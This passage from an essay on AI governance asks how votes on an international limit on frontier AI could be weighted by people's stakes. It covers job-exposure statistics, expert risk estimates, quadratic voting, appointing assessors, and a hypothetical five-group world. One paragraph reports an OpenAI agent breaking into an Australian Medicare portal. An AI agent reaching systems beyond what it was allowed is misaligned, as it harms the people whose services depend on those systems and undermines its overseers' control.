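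When measuring stakes in a limit, a person's gains should be offset only by that person's own losses. If half a country's people would each gain 10 units from a limit and the other half would each lose 9, the average gain is half a unit, but everyone has a stake of at least 9 units.

### Compared with what?

If a pause keeps a patient from getting a cure, she loses nothing compared with her life today, but a great deal compared with the life she would have had without the pause. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula avoids having to choose between these baselines because it compares the options with each other. Her stake is the difference between having the cure and not having it.

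Measuring someone's stake in a limit still requires predicting what would happen without it. Bostrom argues that people would still die of other causes and face other dangers if superintelligence were not developed. Companies might also slow AI development without a limit. Suppose a limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 10%. If the risk would otherwise be 20%, everyone has ten percentage points at stake. If companies would slow down anyway and bring the risk to 12%, only two points depend on the limit, and people who want growth would get a larger share of votes weighted by stake.

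The limit on the ballot also has to be the one that governments would actually impose. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less cooperative countries or to exempt military laboratories, or chips and methods might keep improving so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. A voter may have much less at stake in a flawed pause than in a perfect one, and she may even gain from one and lose from the other.

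When there are three or more options, officials who want to give each person a single weight must decide how to measure that person's stake. Flanigan and colleagues ask whether someone who values the options at 1, 1 and 0 has more or less at stake than someone who values them at 1, 0 and 0. The weight could be the value of a person's best option, or the gap between their best and worst options. Someone whose life would go very well whatever happened would get many votes under the first method and none under the second, so the gap is the better measure of a stake. If each person votes for their favourite of three options and the votes are weighted by the gap, the winner is guaranteed to have at least a third of the highest possible total value. No rule that gives each person a single weight can guarantee more unless it chooses partly at random, but giving each person a separate weight for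 each pair of options can identify the best one.

Another possible baseline is what people are entitled to. On this view, a developer that has to stop a reckless training run loses nothing, because it had no right to the profits from it. This baseline is attractive in clear cases, but people disagree about entitlements at least as much as about limits. Nigeria's government might claim a right to the growth AI would bring, and its neighbours might claim a right not to bear the danger. Simply comparing the options leaves officials fewer such disputes to settle before the vote.

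### Interests that should not count

A gang that uses AI to break into hospitals' computers and demand ransoms would lose income under a limit, but Angell and Huseby exclude interests in harming others, so the gang would get no votes for that loss. The same rule should exclude a government's interest in being able to dominate its neighbours, but not its people's interest in being safe from domination. In practice, a government will describe its interest in dominating others as its people's interest in safety, and officials would need good evidence to tell the two apart.

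This power to exclude interests is dangerous because whoever holds it can take votes from opponents. It is safest when confined to interests that depend on doing something plainly wrong, such as extortion or conquest. Wanting to get rich from AI is not such an interest, even though many people find it unattractive.

It is harder to say whether concern for other people counts as a stake. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that counting life-years leaves out what people want for their children and their wish for the world not to end. Jones acknowledges a related gap in his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Each individual has a 10% chance of dying in both cases, but many people think the risk of extinction is much worse.

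If concern for loved ones added to a person's stake, a child with many loving relatives would count several times and an orphan only once. Bostrom thinks concern for family might roughly cancel out on timing, since people love their parents as well as their children. A simpler solution is to base each person's number of votes on their own life and leave them free to vote with others in mind. A grandmother who would benefit from a quick launch could then vote to pause for her grandchildren's sake.

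### Stakes built up to win votes

If larger stakes bring more votes, people have a reason to increase their stakes. A company that expects a vote on a cap could build data centres that the cap would make worthless. A government could run its hospitals on the most advanced models, or neglect cheap precautions against cyberattacks, and then point to how much its people have to lose.

Measuring lives instead of assets removes much of the incentive. A developer can double its investment without doubling what its shareholders would suffer, especially if they own many other things. But dependence creates real interests. Patients in a hospital that relies on AI would suffer if it failed, whatever the government's motives were. Taking away their votes would be unfair, but officials could ask how long the hospital would need to change its systems and count only the harm it could not avoid in that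 time.

Another remedy is to ignore any stake acquired after a fixed date, such as the day negotiations are announced. This would stop a last-minute rush to build, but it would also favour those who built early. If a country opened its first large data centre a year after the cut-off, its potential losses would not count, even though an American company's potential losses on older data centres would count in full. Pakistan's foreign minister could reasonably call this gatekeeping. A cut-off date should therefore apply only to stakes that were probably created to influence the vote.

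### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. Living people who vote in their own interest may therefore choose too weak a limit.

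Counting future people does not always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI raises living standards but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as the future is given more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer. In his simple example, the same number of people are born each year and AI would double their lifespans, so adding up the value of all those lives would justify accepting an extinction risk of up to 50%.

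Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula for the proportionality principle needs a level of interests for each person under both options, so it has no obvious way to weight someone who would exist under only one. If never being born counts as zero, every possible person has a whole life at stake, and their combined votes could outweigh those of the living. If people who might never exist have no stake, extinction is bad only for those alive when it happens.

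They nevertheless suggest that the electorate could act as trustee for future generations. If every living voter received an equal share of future people's votes, the weights would become more equal. The three people choosing between a ban and a doubling of consumption had net stakes of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.425. Adding 2 units to each would give them 2.4, 2.15 and 2.425, close to one person, one vote. The extra votes would help future people only if the living used them that way, and an 80-year-old who hoped for a cure could cast all of their extra votes for an early launch.

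## What measuring the stakes would require

Before a nurse in Nairobi could cast her share of the votes on a two-year pause, someone would have to estimate how likely serious harm from frontier AI is with the pause and without it, and how much she would lose if the harm came. They would also have to estimate what medicine, income or other benefits of AI she would miss because of the pause. The estimates would have to be on a scale that also covers a shareholder in California and a farmer in Burundi, and officials would have to repeat them for every pair of options on the ballot.

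Under Angell and Huseby's rule, a person's share of the votes depends on everyone else's stakes as well as their own, so a mistake about the stakes of a billion strangers would change it too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say their principle is not a "ready-for-use method".

Officials could try to assess people's stakes directly or use existing statistics to sort people into rough groups. They could also let voters report their own stakes in a way that penalizes exaggeration.

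### Assessment by officials, and the price of a life

Direct assessment could be the most accurate method because officials can investigate, compare evidence and correct false claims. It would also be the most expensive and intrusive. To know how much a pause would set back one person's life, officials would need her medical history, savings and plans. With eight billion people to assess, they would use averages instead. Companies and governments with an interest in the result would offer to supply those averages.

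Even with good data, officials need the common scale, which can cause a lot of trouble, as climate economists learned in 1995. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second report. A chapter led by the British economist David Pearce added up the damage from warming, including deaths, in dollars. Economists usually price a death by what people will pay to avoid a small risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $150 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. People with less money pay less, so the chapter valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in the poorest countries at a tenth of that or less.

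Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small London campaign group, organised opposition to the figures, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, rejected them. Pearce and his colleagues refused to rewrite the chapter, answering that the figures measured what people would pay for safety, not what anyone was worth. However, governments had to approve the summary, and the version they approved disagreed with the published chapter, stating that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

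Pearce's method makes some sense for a country spending its own money. A poor government that spent $1.5 million to prevent each road death would have little left for clinics. But the method works badly when people in one country decide how much danger people in another must bear. If votes on an AI limit were weighted by these prices, 1,000 people facing death in a very poor country would count as much as 100 people facing death in a rich one.

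Officials could correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar when it belongs to a poor person. If a dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income, a poorer person's death valued at $150,000 counts the same as a richer person's death valued at $1.5 million. But a different correction would give a different answer, and officials can't use a survey to determine which is right. It seems better to decide openly that one person's survival counts as much as another's, and to leave officials only to estimate the risks. Governments should also settle this before the calculations start, because in 1995 the argument began once people could see whose lives had been given a lower dollar value.

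### Rough groups and job statistics

Weights can be quite inaccurate and still improve a decision. In the Cambridge housing example, each renter had 100 times as much at stake as each homeowner. An official who underestimated the renters' stake tenfold would give them 10 votes each. For every 100 residents, the 10 renters would then have 100 votes and the 90 homeowners would have 90, so the better option would still win.

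Flanigan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If officials overestimate some people's stakes by up to a factor of ten relative to others', the guaranteed quality of the result falls by at most a factor of ten. With three options, the guarantee would fall from a third of the highest possible total value to a thirtieth, which is poor but still better than equal votes, which provide no guarantee.

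There is some precedent for using rough groups instead of calculating each person's stake. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and other Australians. In a deliberative poll, a selected group of citizens discusses an issue before giving their views. The organisers gave Indigenous people more places in some of the discussion groups than their share of the population, because the subject affected them so much more.

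For frontier AI, the best-developed candidate indicators are estimates of how many jobs AI could affect. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) covers 141 countries. It starts with scores for how much of the work in each occupation AI could do or speed up, then averages them for each country, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Luxembourg, with its large finance industry, scores highest at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scores lowest at 0.14. If these scores set the number of votes per worker, a worker in Luxembourg would have 2.6 times as many votes as a worker in Burundi.

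The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Labour Organization (ILO) have published estimates by income group. The National's *AI to affect about one in four jobs globally, IMF says* (2024) reported the IMF's figures, and UN News (2025) reported the ILO's. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) used the ILO's index with detailed surveys from more countries.

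| Estimate | Jobs exposed in rich countries | Jobs exposed in poor countries | Votes per worker, rich to poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, in The National | 60% | 26% | 2.3 to 1 |
| ILO, in UN News | 34% | 11% | 3.1 to 1 |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 32% | 15% | 2.1 to 1 |

Exposure is higher in rich countries in all three estimates. But using the 15% estimate instead of the 11% one would give workers in poor countries over a third more votes, even though both are based on the same index of occupations. A government that wanted more votes could argue for the estimate that suited it without falsifying anything.

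Murugan and colleagues stress that exposure is neither good nor bad in itself and does not predict job losses. According to IMF slides (2024), 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed, made up of 27% where AI is more likely to help the worker and 33% where it is less likely to. This uncertainty is not necessarily a problem for weighting votes, because a translator who fears AI and a consultant who profits from it could both have a lot at stake, and each could vote accordingly. But the share of a person's tasks that AI could do is a poor measure of what would happen to her life, partly because losing a job is far worse without savings or unemployment benefits.

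The scores are also less comparable between countries than they look. The ILO's index began with a list of nearly 30,000 tasks from Polish occupations. Gmyrek and colleagues find that workers in developing countries do substantially less of the analytical work that AI is best at, even in the same occupations, so the usual measures overstate their exposure. But most of those whose jobs AI could replace have an internet connection, while many of those it could help do not. The losses may therefore reach poor countries before the gains, which a single percentage can't show.

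A country's stakes can depend on jobs in another country. Tajikistan's own exposure is below average, but money sent home from Russia makes up 37% of its economy. Since AI could affect many jobs in Russia, counting this money raises Tajikistan above the average. National averages also hide differences within countries. In the Philippines women score 0.30 and men 0.22, while in Pakistan men score higher. Murugan and colleagues lack the detailed job data to calculate a score for China, which would have to be part of any serious limit.

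A more basic problem is that these figures measure what present systems can do. A cap on training more capable models would leave present systems on the market, so a call-centre worker in Manila might lose her job with or without it. Her stake in the cap is the difference it would make to her, which no exposure index estimates. The indices also don't count a pandemic, a cure or an attack on a hospital's computers, and they leave out children and retired people because they have no jobs.

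Other indicators have similar gaps. The IMF's *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026) uses an index of how well prepared countries are for AI. A badly prepared country may gain less from AI and so have less to lose from a limit, but disruption may also hurt it more, giving it more to gain from a limit. Officials cannot determine from the index whether to give such a country more votes or fewer. Giving it more would also reward its government for neglecting schools and networks.

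Sorting people into rough groups still takes little effort, and national statistics are hard to change quickly. Such groups would be most useful where officials can defend the difference between them without a long calculation, as in the Australian poll. Exposure to job change falls far short of that standard for a limit on frontier AI.

### Making voters pay for their votes

People who are simply asked how much they have at stake can exaggerate. Quadratic voting discourages this by charging them the square of the number of votes they cast on an issue, so two votes cost four times as much as one, and ten cost a hundred times as much. In the version that Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed, people pay with money. Flanigan and colleagues object that this underestimates the stakes of poorer voters. If two people have equally much at stake but a dollar matters four times as much to one of them,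 she will buy a quarter as many votes.

Voters could instead receive equal budgets of points. If a voter has 100 points for two issues, a limit on AI and a trade treaty, and the treaty matters a third more to her, she would spend 64 points on eight votes on the treaty and 36 on six votes on the limit. Each extra vote on an issue takes more points than the last, so she does best to divide her votes in proportion to what she has at stake. If every vote took the same number of points, she would do best to spend them all on the treaty.

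A neighbour with ten times as much at stake in both issues would also cast eight votes on one and six on the other. The way people divide their points shows what matters most to each of them, but not who has more at stake overall. Flanigan and colleagues suggest choosing the issues so that everyone has a lot at stake in at least one. A vote on public transport, which matters to people without cars, could be paired with one on repairing potholes, which matters to drivers. But drivers who live beside a planned bus stop have a lot at stake in both. Adding a third issue to correct for this might upset the balance among everyone else. If a vote on an AI limit shared a ballot with debt relief and fishing rights, whoever chose those issues would in effect decide how many points each country had left for AI.

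In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl explain that without payments, it is generally impossible to find out how strong one person's interests are compared with another's. They propose choosing a common scale and allowing each person to impose the same loss on everyone else. For a large population with a certain kind of preferences, they prove that some outcome satisfies this rule and also does the most good on that scale. They do not examine whether people would report their wishes honestly.

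When there is only one issue, the outcome under this method is the median of what people want. If five equally large groups wanted caps of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 units, the cap would be 3, no matter how strongly the last group wanted 100. A body that set only a single cap therefore couldn't use this method to learn who had the most at stake.

The units can matter too. In a procedure that Hylland and Zeckhauser studied in 1979, a voter who moves an issue uses points equal to the square of the number of units moved. Lengthening a pause by a year would take 1 point if the ballot used years and 144 if it used months. Immorlica and colleagues avoid this by setting the points needed to move each issue according to how much everyone else cares about it.

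Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed, let voters save votes instead of using points. Each voter receives a vote at every meeting and may keep it for later. A country could abstain at six meetings on technical standards and then cast seven votes on a training cap at the seventh. The system is easy to run and understand, but it helps only if some meetings matter less to a country than others and the one that matters most doesn't come first.

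Requiring governments to spend points to report their stakes allows another kind of manipulation. Two allied governments could buy seven votes each for 98 points in total, while one government would need 196 points to buy fourteen. A rich government could therefore gain by paying small ones to vote with it. Governments would also save their points if they thought the United States or China would ignore the result, and officials would mistake this for a lack of interest.

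Above all, these methods record what people believe is at stake, so pricing votes cannot separate strong feelings from large stakes. A farmer who has never heard of frontier AI would spend nothing on it, even if it could kill her, while someone who read a frightening article the day before might spend everything.

### Who sets the probability of disaster?

Whether officials or voters judge the stakes, they need some idea of how likely disaster is. Suppose a limit would remove a chance *p* of losing 100 units, but would also remove a benefit worth 5 units. A person's net stake is the difference between 100*p* and 5. If the risk is 1%, her net stake is 4 units against the limit; at 5% it is zero, and at 20% it is 15 units in favour. The estimate of *p* therefore determines both how many votes she gets and which way she ought to use them.

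Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ enough to matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean about 16%. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, although this outcome cannot be more likely from one specific cause than from AI in general.

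If the limit removed the whole risk, these estimates would give the following stakes.

| Estimate | Risk | Stake in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | 4.6 against |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, median | 3% | 2 against |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | None |
| AI researchers asked about loss of control, median | 10% | 5 in favour |
| AI researchers, mean | 16% | 11 in favour |

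The estimates cover different events and periods, and they predate the systems that companies now sell. None shows how much a particular limit would reduce the risk, which officials would need to know. If a pause removed only half the danger, a person would have to face a risk above 10%, rather than 5%, for the pause to be worth losing 5 units of benefit.

If everyone had the same loss and the same benefit at stake, everyone would have the same number of votes whatever the value of *p*, except at exactly 5%, when nobody would have any. Real populations are less uniform. For example, a patient whom AI might cure could lose 20 units of benefit under the limit, while a farmer could lose only 1, even though both would lose 100 in a disaster.

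| Risk that the limit removes | Patient's stake | Farmer's stake | Patient's share of their votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 against | None | 100% |
| 5% | 15 against | 4 in favour | 79% |
| 10% | 10 against | 9 in favour | 53% |
| 15% | 5 against | 14 in favour | 26% |
| 20% | None | 19 in favour | 0% |

An official who chose a figure from this range would be deciding who wins. That makes it much harder to defend Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply that stakes show only the intensity of people's interests, not their direction, because here the calculation gives both.

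Their reply still holds in some cases. An official might put the risk at 5% without knowing whether the limit would deprive a particular person of 1 unit of benefit or 9. If the limit's protection is worth 5 units to her, she has 4 units at stake either way, and only she can say whether she is for the limit or against it. But this works only because the official is uncertain about her life rather than about the risk.

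Flanigan and colleagues prove that their result tolerates rough estimates of stakes, but this also helps little. The tolerance depends on the size of officials' errors relative to the true stake, and a small error about the risk can cause a large relative error in the net stake. For someone with 5 units of benefit to lose, the net stake is 0.1 if the risk is 5.1% and 1 if it is 6%. If officials estimated the risk at 6% when it was really 5.1%, they would give her ten times too many votes.

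Each voter's own estimate of the risk could be used instead. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing objectionable in people voting on conflicting beliefs if all the beliefs are reasonably informed, but how many votes each person gets is a separate problem. If officials set the weights and think the risk is 1%, a farmer who believes it is 20% gets no votes to express that belief. If her own estimate set her weight, she could claim a risk of 90% and receive 89 votes, and moderate people would have the least say.

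Officials might average the expert estimates to avoid taking a side on the risk, but they would still have to choose how to average, and that choice would change the votes. If they treated every risk between 1% and 20% as equally likely, the average would be 10.5%, and the patient and the farmer would get equal votes. But they could just as reasonably assume that the risk was as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 10% and 20%. Applied to the whole range, that assumption gives an average of about 6.3%, and the patient would get 72% of the votes.

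A more modest rule would give one group more votes than another only if it had more at stake at every credible level of risk. A patient who would lose 30 units of benefit has more at stake than one who would lose 20 at any risk between 1% and 20%, so she could have extra votes even while the level of risk was disputed. Neither the patient nor the farmer has more at stake at every level, so they would get equal votes, as would most of the world. Officials would still have to decide which estimates were credible, but agreeing on a range is much easier than agreeing on a number.

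### Who would appoint the assessors?

The UN's scientific panel on AI is the obvious candidate to measure the stakes. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and, over American objections, appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from the Secretary-General's list of recommendations. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country.

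The panel's mandate covers only part of this work. Its annual report summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel could therefore report the range of expert estimates of the risk and explain what the job figures leave out, but choosing one estimate and turning it into votes would mean prescribing policy. The mandate also excludes military matters, so the panel could not assess what people have at stake when a limit binds their country but not its rival.

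The General Assembly could widen the mandate with a new resolution. But if the members' findings decided how many votes each country had, governments would fight much harder over who the members were. The IPCC dispute arose even though the figures in question weren't used to allocate power.

Any way of appointing assessors also gives some people a say before anyone has measured the stakes. If the UN General Assembly chose them, Barbados and India would have one vote each, even though the assessors would be deciding whether the two countries should have equal say. Weighting the votes by stake would require measuring the stakes first. One possible solution is the method used in many commercial arbitrations, in which each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. States that want a limit could name some of the assessors, and states that oppose one could name others. Undecided states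 would need places on the body too.

Dividing the work would also help. Statisticians could collect the data on jobs and health, and scientists could set the range of credible risks. Representatives who answer to the public should decide how to value a life and how much priority the worse off are owed, because these are moral questions. If governments agreed on the formula before they knew how much say it would give them, they would have less reason to skew it in their favor. They could still guess some of the results, however. The United States, for example, could easily work out whether counting each life equally would raise or lower its share.

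Companies would influence the estimates however the assessors were appointed, because their staff know the most about what the newest models can do. The companies would also have to obey the limit. An assessor who relied on their figures would need the power to test the models independently. Otherwise, a developer could change everyone's voting weights by reporting a lower risk.

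## Shares for developing states, excluded states and people who bear only risk

If governments agreed on a formula before anyone calculated its results, they would have to guess how it would affect them. A hypothetical world with five groups of people shows how widely the results can vary. Its populations and incomes loosely resemble real ones, but the stakes are made up.

### Five groups and one limit

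The frontier states, where the leading developers are based, have 1.8 billion people, about as many as the United States and China together. Other rich states have 1.1 billion. Another three billion people live in developing states that expect AI to bring growth, better schools and new medicines. The risk-only populations, two billion people, are exposed to the danger but expect no benefit from the technology, perhaps because they have no electricity or internet connection. The last 0.3 billion live in excluded states, which have no seat in the body that sets the limit but are constrained by it.

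The proposed limit would spare everyone the same 10 units of harm, but the AI benefits it would take away differ from group to group. People in frontier states would lose the most because they own the industry. People in excluded states would lose nearly as much because the limit would cut them off from chips that members could still buy.

| Group | People (billions) | Income per head | Harm avoided | Benefits lost | Net stake per person |
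|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | 1.8 | $25,000 | 10 | 16 | 6 against |
| Other rich states | 1.1 | $40,000 | 10 | 4 | 6 in favour |
| Developing states expecting gains | 3.0 | $6,000 | 10 | 11 | 1 against |
| Risk-only populations | 2.0 | $3,500 | 10 | 0 | 10 in favour |
| Excluded states | 0.3 | $10,000 | 10 | 14 | 4 against |

Each group's share of the votes depends on how officials measure a person's stake.

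| Group | Equal stakes | Stakes in money | Net stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier states | 22% | 38% | 26% |
| Other rich states | 13% | 38% | 16% |
| Developing states expecting gains | 37% | 15% | 7% |
| Risk-only populations | 24% | 6% | 48% |
| Excluded states | 4% | 3% | 3% |

With equal stakes, the votes simply follow population, as they roughly would if extinction were the only danger.

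For the money column, officials assume that everyone has the same fraction of their income at stake. The average income in this world is about $14,300. People in other rich states earn 2.8 times that, so their share rises from 13% to 38%. The frontier states' share also rises to 38%. Their people are poorer on average than those in other rich states, because most live in a middle-income country, as in China, but there are more of them. The risk-only populations earn a quarter of the average, so their share falls from 24% to 6%. The calculation uses no information about AI, so it would give the same shares for a vote on an unrelated subject.

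Net stakes average about 5 units. People in frontier and other rich states have slightly more than that, so their shares are a little larger than their shares of the population. The risk-only populations have twice the average because they have no lost benefits to subtract from the 10 units of harm, so their share doubles to 48%.

The developing states' share of the votes falls from 37% to 7%, although AI could change their people's lives a great deal. With the limit, each person there would avoid 10 units of harm and lose 11 units of benefits. These effects total 21 units, over twice as much as for someone in the risk-only populations, but they almost cancel, so the person is about equally well off with or without the limit. Adding the effects instead of subtracting them would give the developing states 41% of the votes, the largest share of any group.

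The choice of measure also decides whether the limit passes. The limit fails by 5.1 billion to 3.1 billion with equal votes, by 56% to 44% with votes weighted by income, and by more than three to one with votes weighted by the sum of the two effects. It passes by 64% to 36% with votes weighted by net stake. If the figures are right, passing it is the best result, because the people who gain from the limit gain 26.6 billion units in total and the others lose 15 billion.

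### When each group votes as a bloc

Vote shares can be a misleading measure of power if each group casts all its votes together. Suppose stakes are measured in money and the limit needs more than half the votes. Any two of the three largest groups can then pass it, so the developing states, with 15%, have as much voting power as the frontier states or the other rich states, with 38% each. The risk-only populations and the excluded states, some 2.3 billion people, have no voting power because their votes can never change the result. Even if both side with the frontier states, the three groups together have only 47%.

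Net stakes produce a different imbalance. The risk-only populations, with 48% of the votes, can win with any one partner, even the excluded states with 3%. The other four groups can defeat them only by voting together. The excluded states therefore have as much voting power as the frontier states, which have nine times as many votes.

Real governments wouldn't form five such disciplined blocs. Dozens of developing states would vote separately and often disagree, which would spread voting power more evenly. But large countries usually cast a single vote for all their people, so some of the problem would remain.

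### Developing states, with much to gain and much to lose

A formula that gives more than a third of humanity 7% of the votes should be based on very good measurements, because small errors can change a net stake a lot. If people in this group would lose 15 units of benefits instead of 11, their share would be 28%, and the limit would fail by 27 billion votes to 26.6 billion.

Individual stakes can also be much larger than the average stake. Suppose half of the three billion would lose 5 units of benefits under the limit and the other half 17. The average loss is still 11 units, but the first half now has a stake of 5 units in favour of the limit and the second half has a stake of 7 units against it. The proportionality principle requires weighing each person separately, which gives the developing states 32% of the votes.

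The larger share would do harm if governments cast it as a bloc. All 18 billion votes would go against the limit, because the opponents have more at stake, and the limit would fail by 30 billion to 26.6 billion. If the two halves voted separately, the limit would pass comfortably. A body that measures stakes person by person should therefore let a country split its votes. If it requires bloc votes, it has to let gains and losses within each country cancel, which will leave divided countries with little say.

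The argument for giving developing states a large say usually starts from their need for growth, which Nigeria's vice president raised at the UN. In September, the BRICS group of large emerging economies adopted a declaration in New Delhi that identifies opportunities for AI in health care, energy and manufacturing and calls for wider access to AI resources, according to an opinion piece in the South African technology outlet ITWeb. The piece expresses hope that AI will improve farming and medical diagnosis, and says that regulation should make innovation safe without slowing it.

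Exposure to risk is a reason to give poor countries more say, since they are less able to cope with a pandemic or a cyberattack. Their growth also depends on computers owned by others, who might raise prices or cut off access. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else.

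In the invented world, a modest doubt about access to the benefits would change which side the developing states should take. If their people had only a four in five chance of getting the 11 units of benefits, their expected loss under the limit would be 8.8 units. They would then have 1.2 units at stake in favour of the limit instead of 1 against it, and about 9% of the votes. An assessor in Geneva probably can't judge for their governments whether to trust the owners of the machines.

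Giving priority to the worse off would help the developing states only slightly. If officials counted every unit twice in the developing states and the risk-only populations, the developing states' share would rise from 7% to 9%, because it starts so small. The risk-only populations would have 62% and could win every vote alone.

The developing states have a much better claim to a say in the terms of a limit. Suppose they propose that frontier and other rich states share medicines, models and computing power with them. Sharing would restore 9 of the 11 units their people would lose, while each person in the richer states would lose 2 units. In a vote between a limit with sharing and one without it, the developing states would have 82% of the votes. The limit with sharing would then beat no limit by about three to one, with the developing states on the winning side.

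Two networks of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, have already asked the UN's dialogue on AI to invest in public computing power for the whole world, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They also want AI cooperation to follow a principle from climate diplomacy, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives every state duties but heavier ones to those that did more to cause the problem or can do more about it. A cap on training could follow the same principle by binding the largest developers first. But it would have to bind latecomers before they caught up, because a model built in a poor country can be just as dangerous.

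South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed at the New Delhi summit that BRICS set up an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI. Developing states could use it to check claims about AI's dangers that they now hear mainly from American companies and governments. If they came to believe those claims, the mechanism could also help run a release test.

All this requires that developing states can put their own options on the ballot.

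### Excluded states, and whether offenders keep their stakes

A state may have no seat because nobody invited it, because other governments don't recognise its government, or because it broke the rules, for instance by hiding a data centre. Even China is an excluded state under the American chip rule of November.

Leaving out the excluded states doesn't change the result of the vote on the limit, because they would have only 3 or 4% of the votes on any of the three measures. Their exclusion matters more when the members decide who bears the burdens. Suppose the members could save each of their people a tenth of a unit by moving the whole burden of inspections onto the excluded states, leaving each person there 5 units worse off. The members would gain 0.79 billion units in total and the excluded states would lose 1.5 billion. If only members voted, the plan would pass unanimously. If the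 excluded states also voted, and votes were in proportion to stakes, they would have about two thirds of the votes on this plan and would defeat it.

The proportionality principle gives little reason to refuse a seat to states that have done nothing wrong. Even if such a state accepted terms such as access to chips in return for membership without a vote, its consent may not justify them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny that joining an association voluntarily justifies undemocratic power within it, and they doubt that people whom poverty pushes into bad jobs have chosen them freely. A state that needs chips for its hospitals isn't in a much better position to refuse.

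Punishment is a more difficult case. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people who commit serious crimes may forfeit some of their citizens' rights but still have stakes in many political decisions, especially those that will affect them once they are free. They conclude that taking away prisoners' votes is usually unjustified. The argument seems even stronger for the people of an offending state, since most of them had no part in the offence. If a government secretly trains a forbidden model, a bus driver in its capital still has as much to lose in a pandemic as before.

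The comparison fails in one important respect. A prisoner who votes is both the offender and the person with the stake, but in a body of states the offending government would cast the vote for the bus driver, who has the stake. The government might use that vote to protect its secret programme, or trade it for lighter penalties. Angell and Huseby's rule against counting interests in harming others would give the government fewer votes, but would not change how it used them.

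Separating the vote from other privileges can answer part of this. A state could vote on the level of a cap without learning where inspectors will go next, just as a prisoner can vote without seeing the guards' timetable. It could also lose its access to chips and its right to nominate officials while keeping its vote. An offending government with a few per cent of the votes would then have little chance to do damage, unless the other votes were nearly tied.

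If even that is too dangerous, someone else could cast the votes on the people's behalf. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's more basic principle allows this, because it concerns the representation of people's interests. People can keep their claim to be represented even when their government forfeits its claim to represent them.

Somebody would also have to decide which states are offenders. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept denying small children the vote, partly because age is a public test that stigmatises nobody. There is no comparable test for governments, and a majority that could take away a state's votes by calling it an offender would be tempted to do so before a close decision. An independent court should decide who is an offender, under rules set in advance, and the penalty should have an end date.

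### People who bear only risk

People who bear only risk have the simplest case for more say. They would lose nothing under the limit and would be spared 10 units of harm, so they have no benefit for which they might reasonably accept the danger. Equal votes would let 5.1 billion people who expect to gain from AI impose that danger on them.

Harm from AI crosses borders. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australians rely on Medicare whether or not they use chatbots, and they had no vote on how an American company trained or supervised its agent.

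Australians, though, benefit from AI as well as bearing its risks. Many use it at work, and they would be among the first to get new medicines it helped to discover. In the invented world they belong to the other rich states, which have 4 units of benefits against the 10 units of harm. The break-in would be a better example of risk without benefit if it had hit a vaccination register in a country where hardly anyone was online. One intrusion is also weak evidence of the size of the danger. The 10 units mostly stand for disasters such as pandemics, and a break-in that someone notices and stops may do patients very little harm.

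The 48% share depends on the assumption that these people gain nothing from AI, which may be too pessimistic. Vaccines from laboratories in rich countries eventually reached villages without electricity, and drugs found with AI's help might too. If each person in the risk-only populations would lose 3 units of benefits under the limit, their share would drop to 39% and the limit would still pass. At 6 units, their share would be 27% and the limit would narrowly fail. A government that wants a strict limit therefore has a reason to say that its rural population has no hope of gaining from AI, and might even have a reason not to connect it.

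The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance say that poorer countries supply badly paid labour for training AI models, along with minerals, land, energy and water, but have little power to shape the technology or benefit from it. This is a good argument for giving the affected communities a say over mines, wages and data centres. It is less clear how it applies to a limit on frontier AI, because a cap on the largest models might not change the mines. If the cap did reduce demand for cobalt, some miners would breathe cleaner air, while others would lose their jobs and so no longer bear only risk.

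People who bear only the risks of frontier AI share their countries with people who could gain a great deal from it. A farmer without a telephone line, for example, may live in the same country as a software developer in the capital. Averaging their stakes would put their country among the developing states and give both of them few votes. Claims like the farmer's are therefore the hardest to satisfy through a body in which only states vote.

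### Governments as voters

Governments are the obvious candidates to cast the votes. They can negotiate for years and turn a decision into law.

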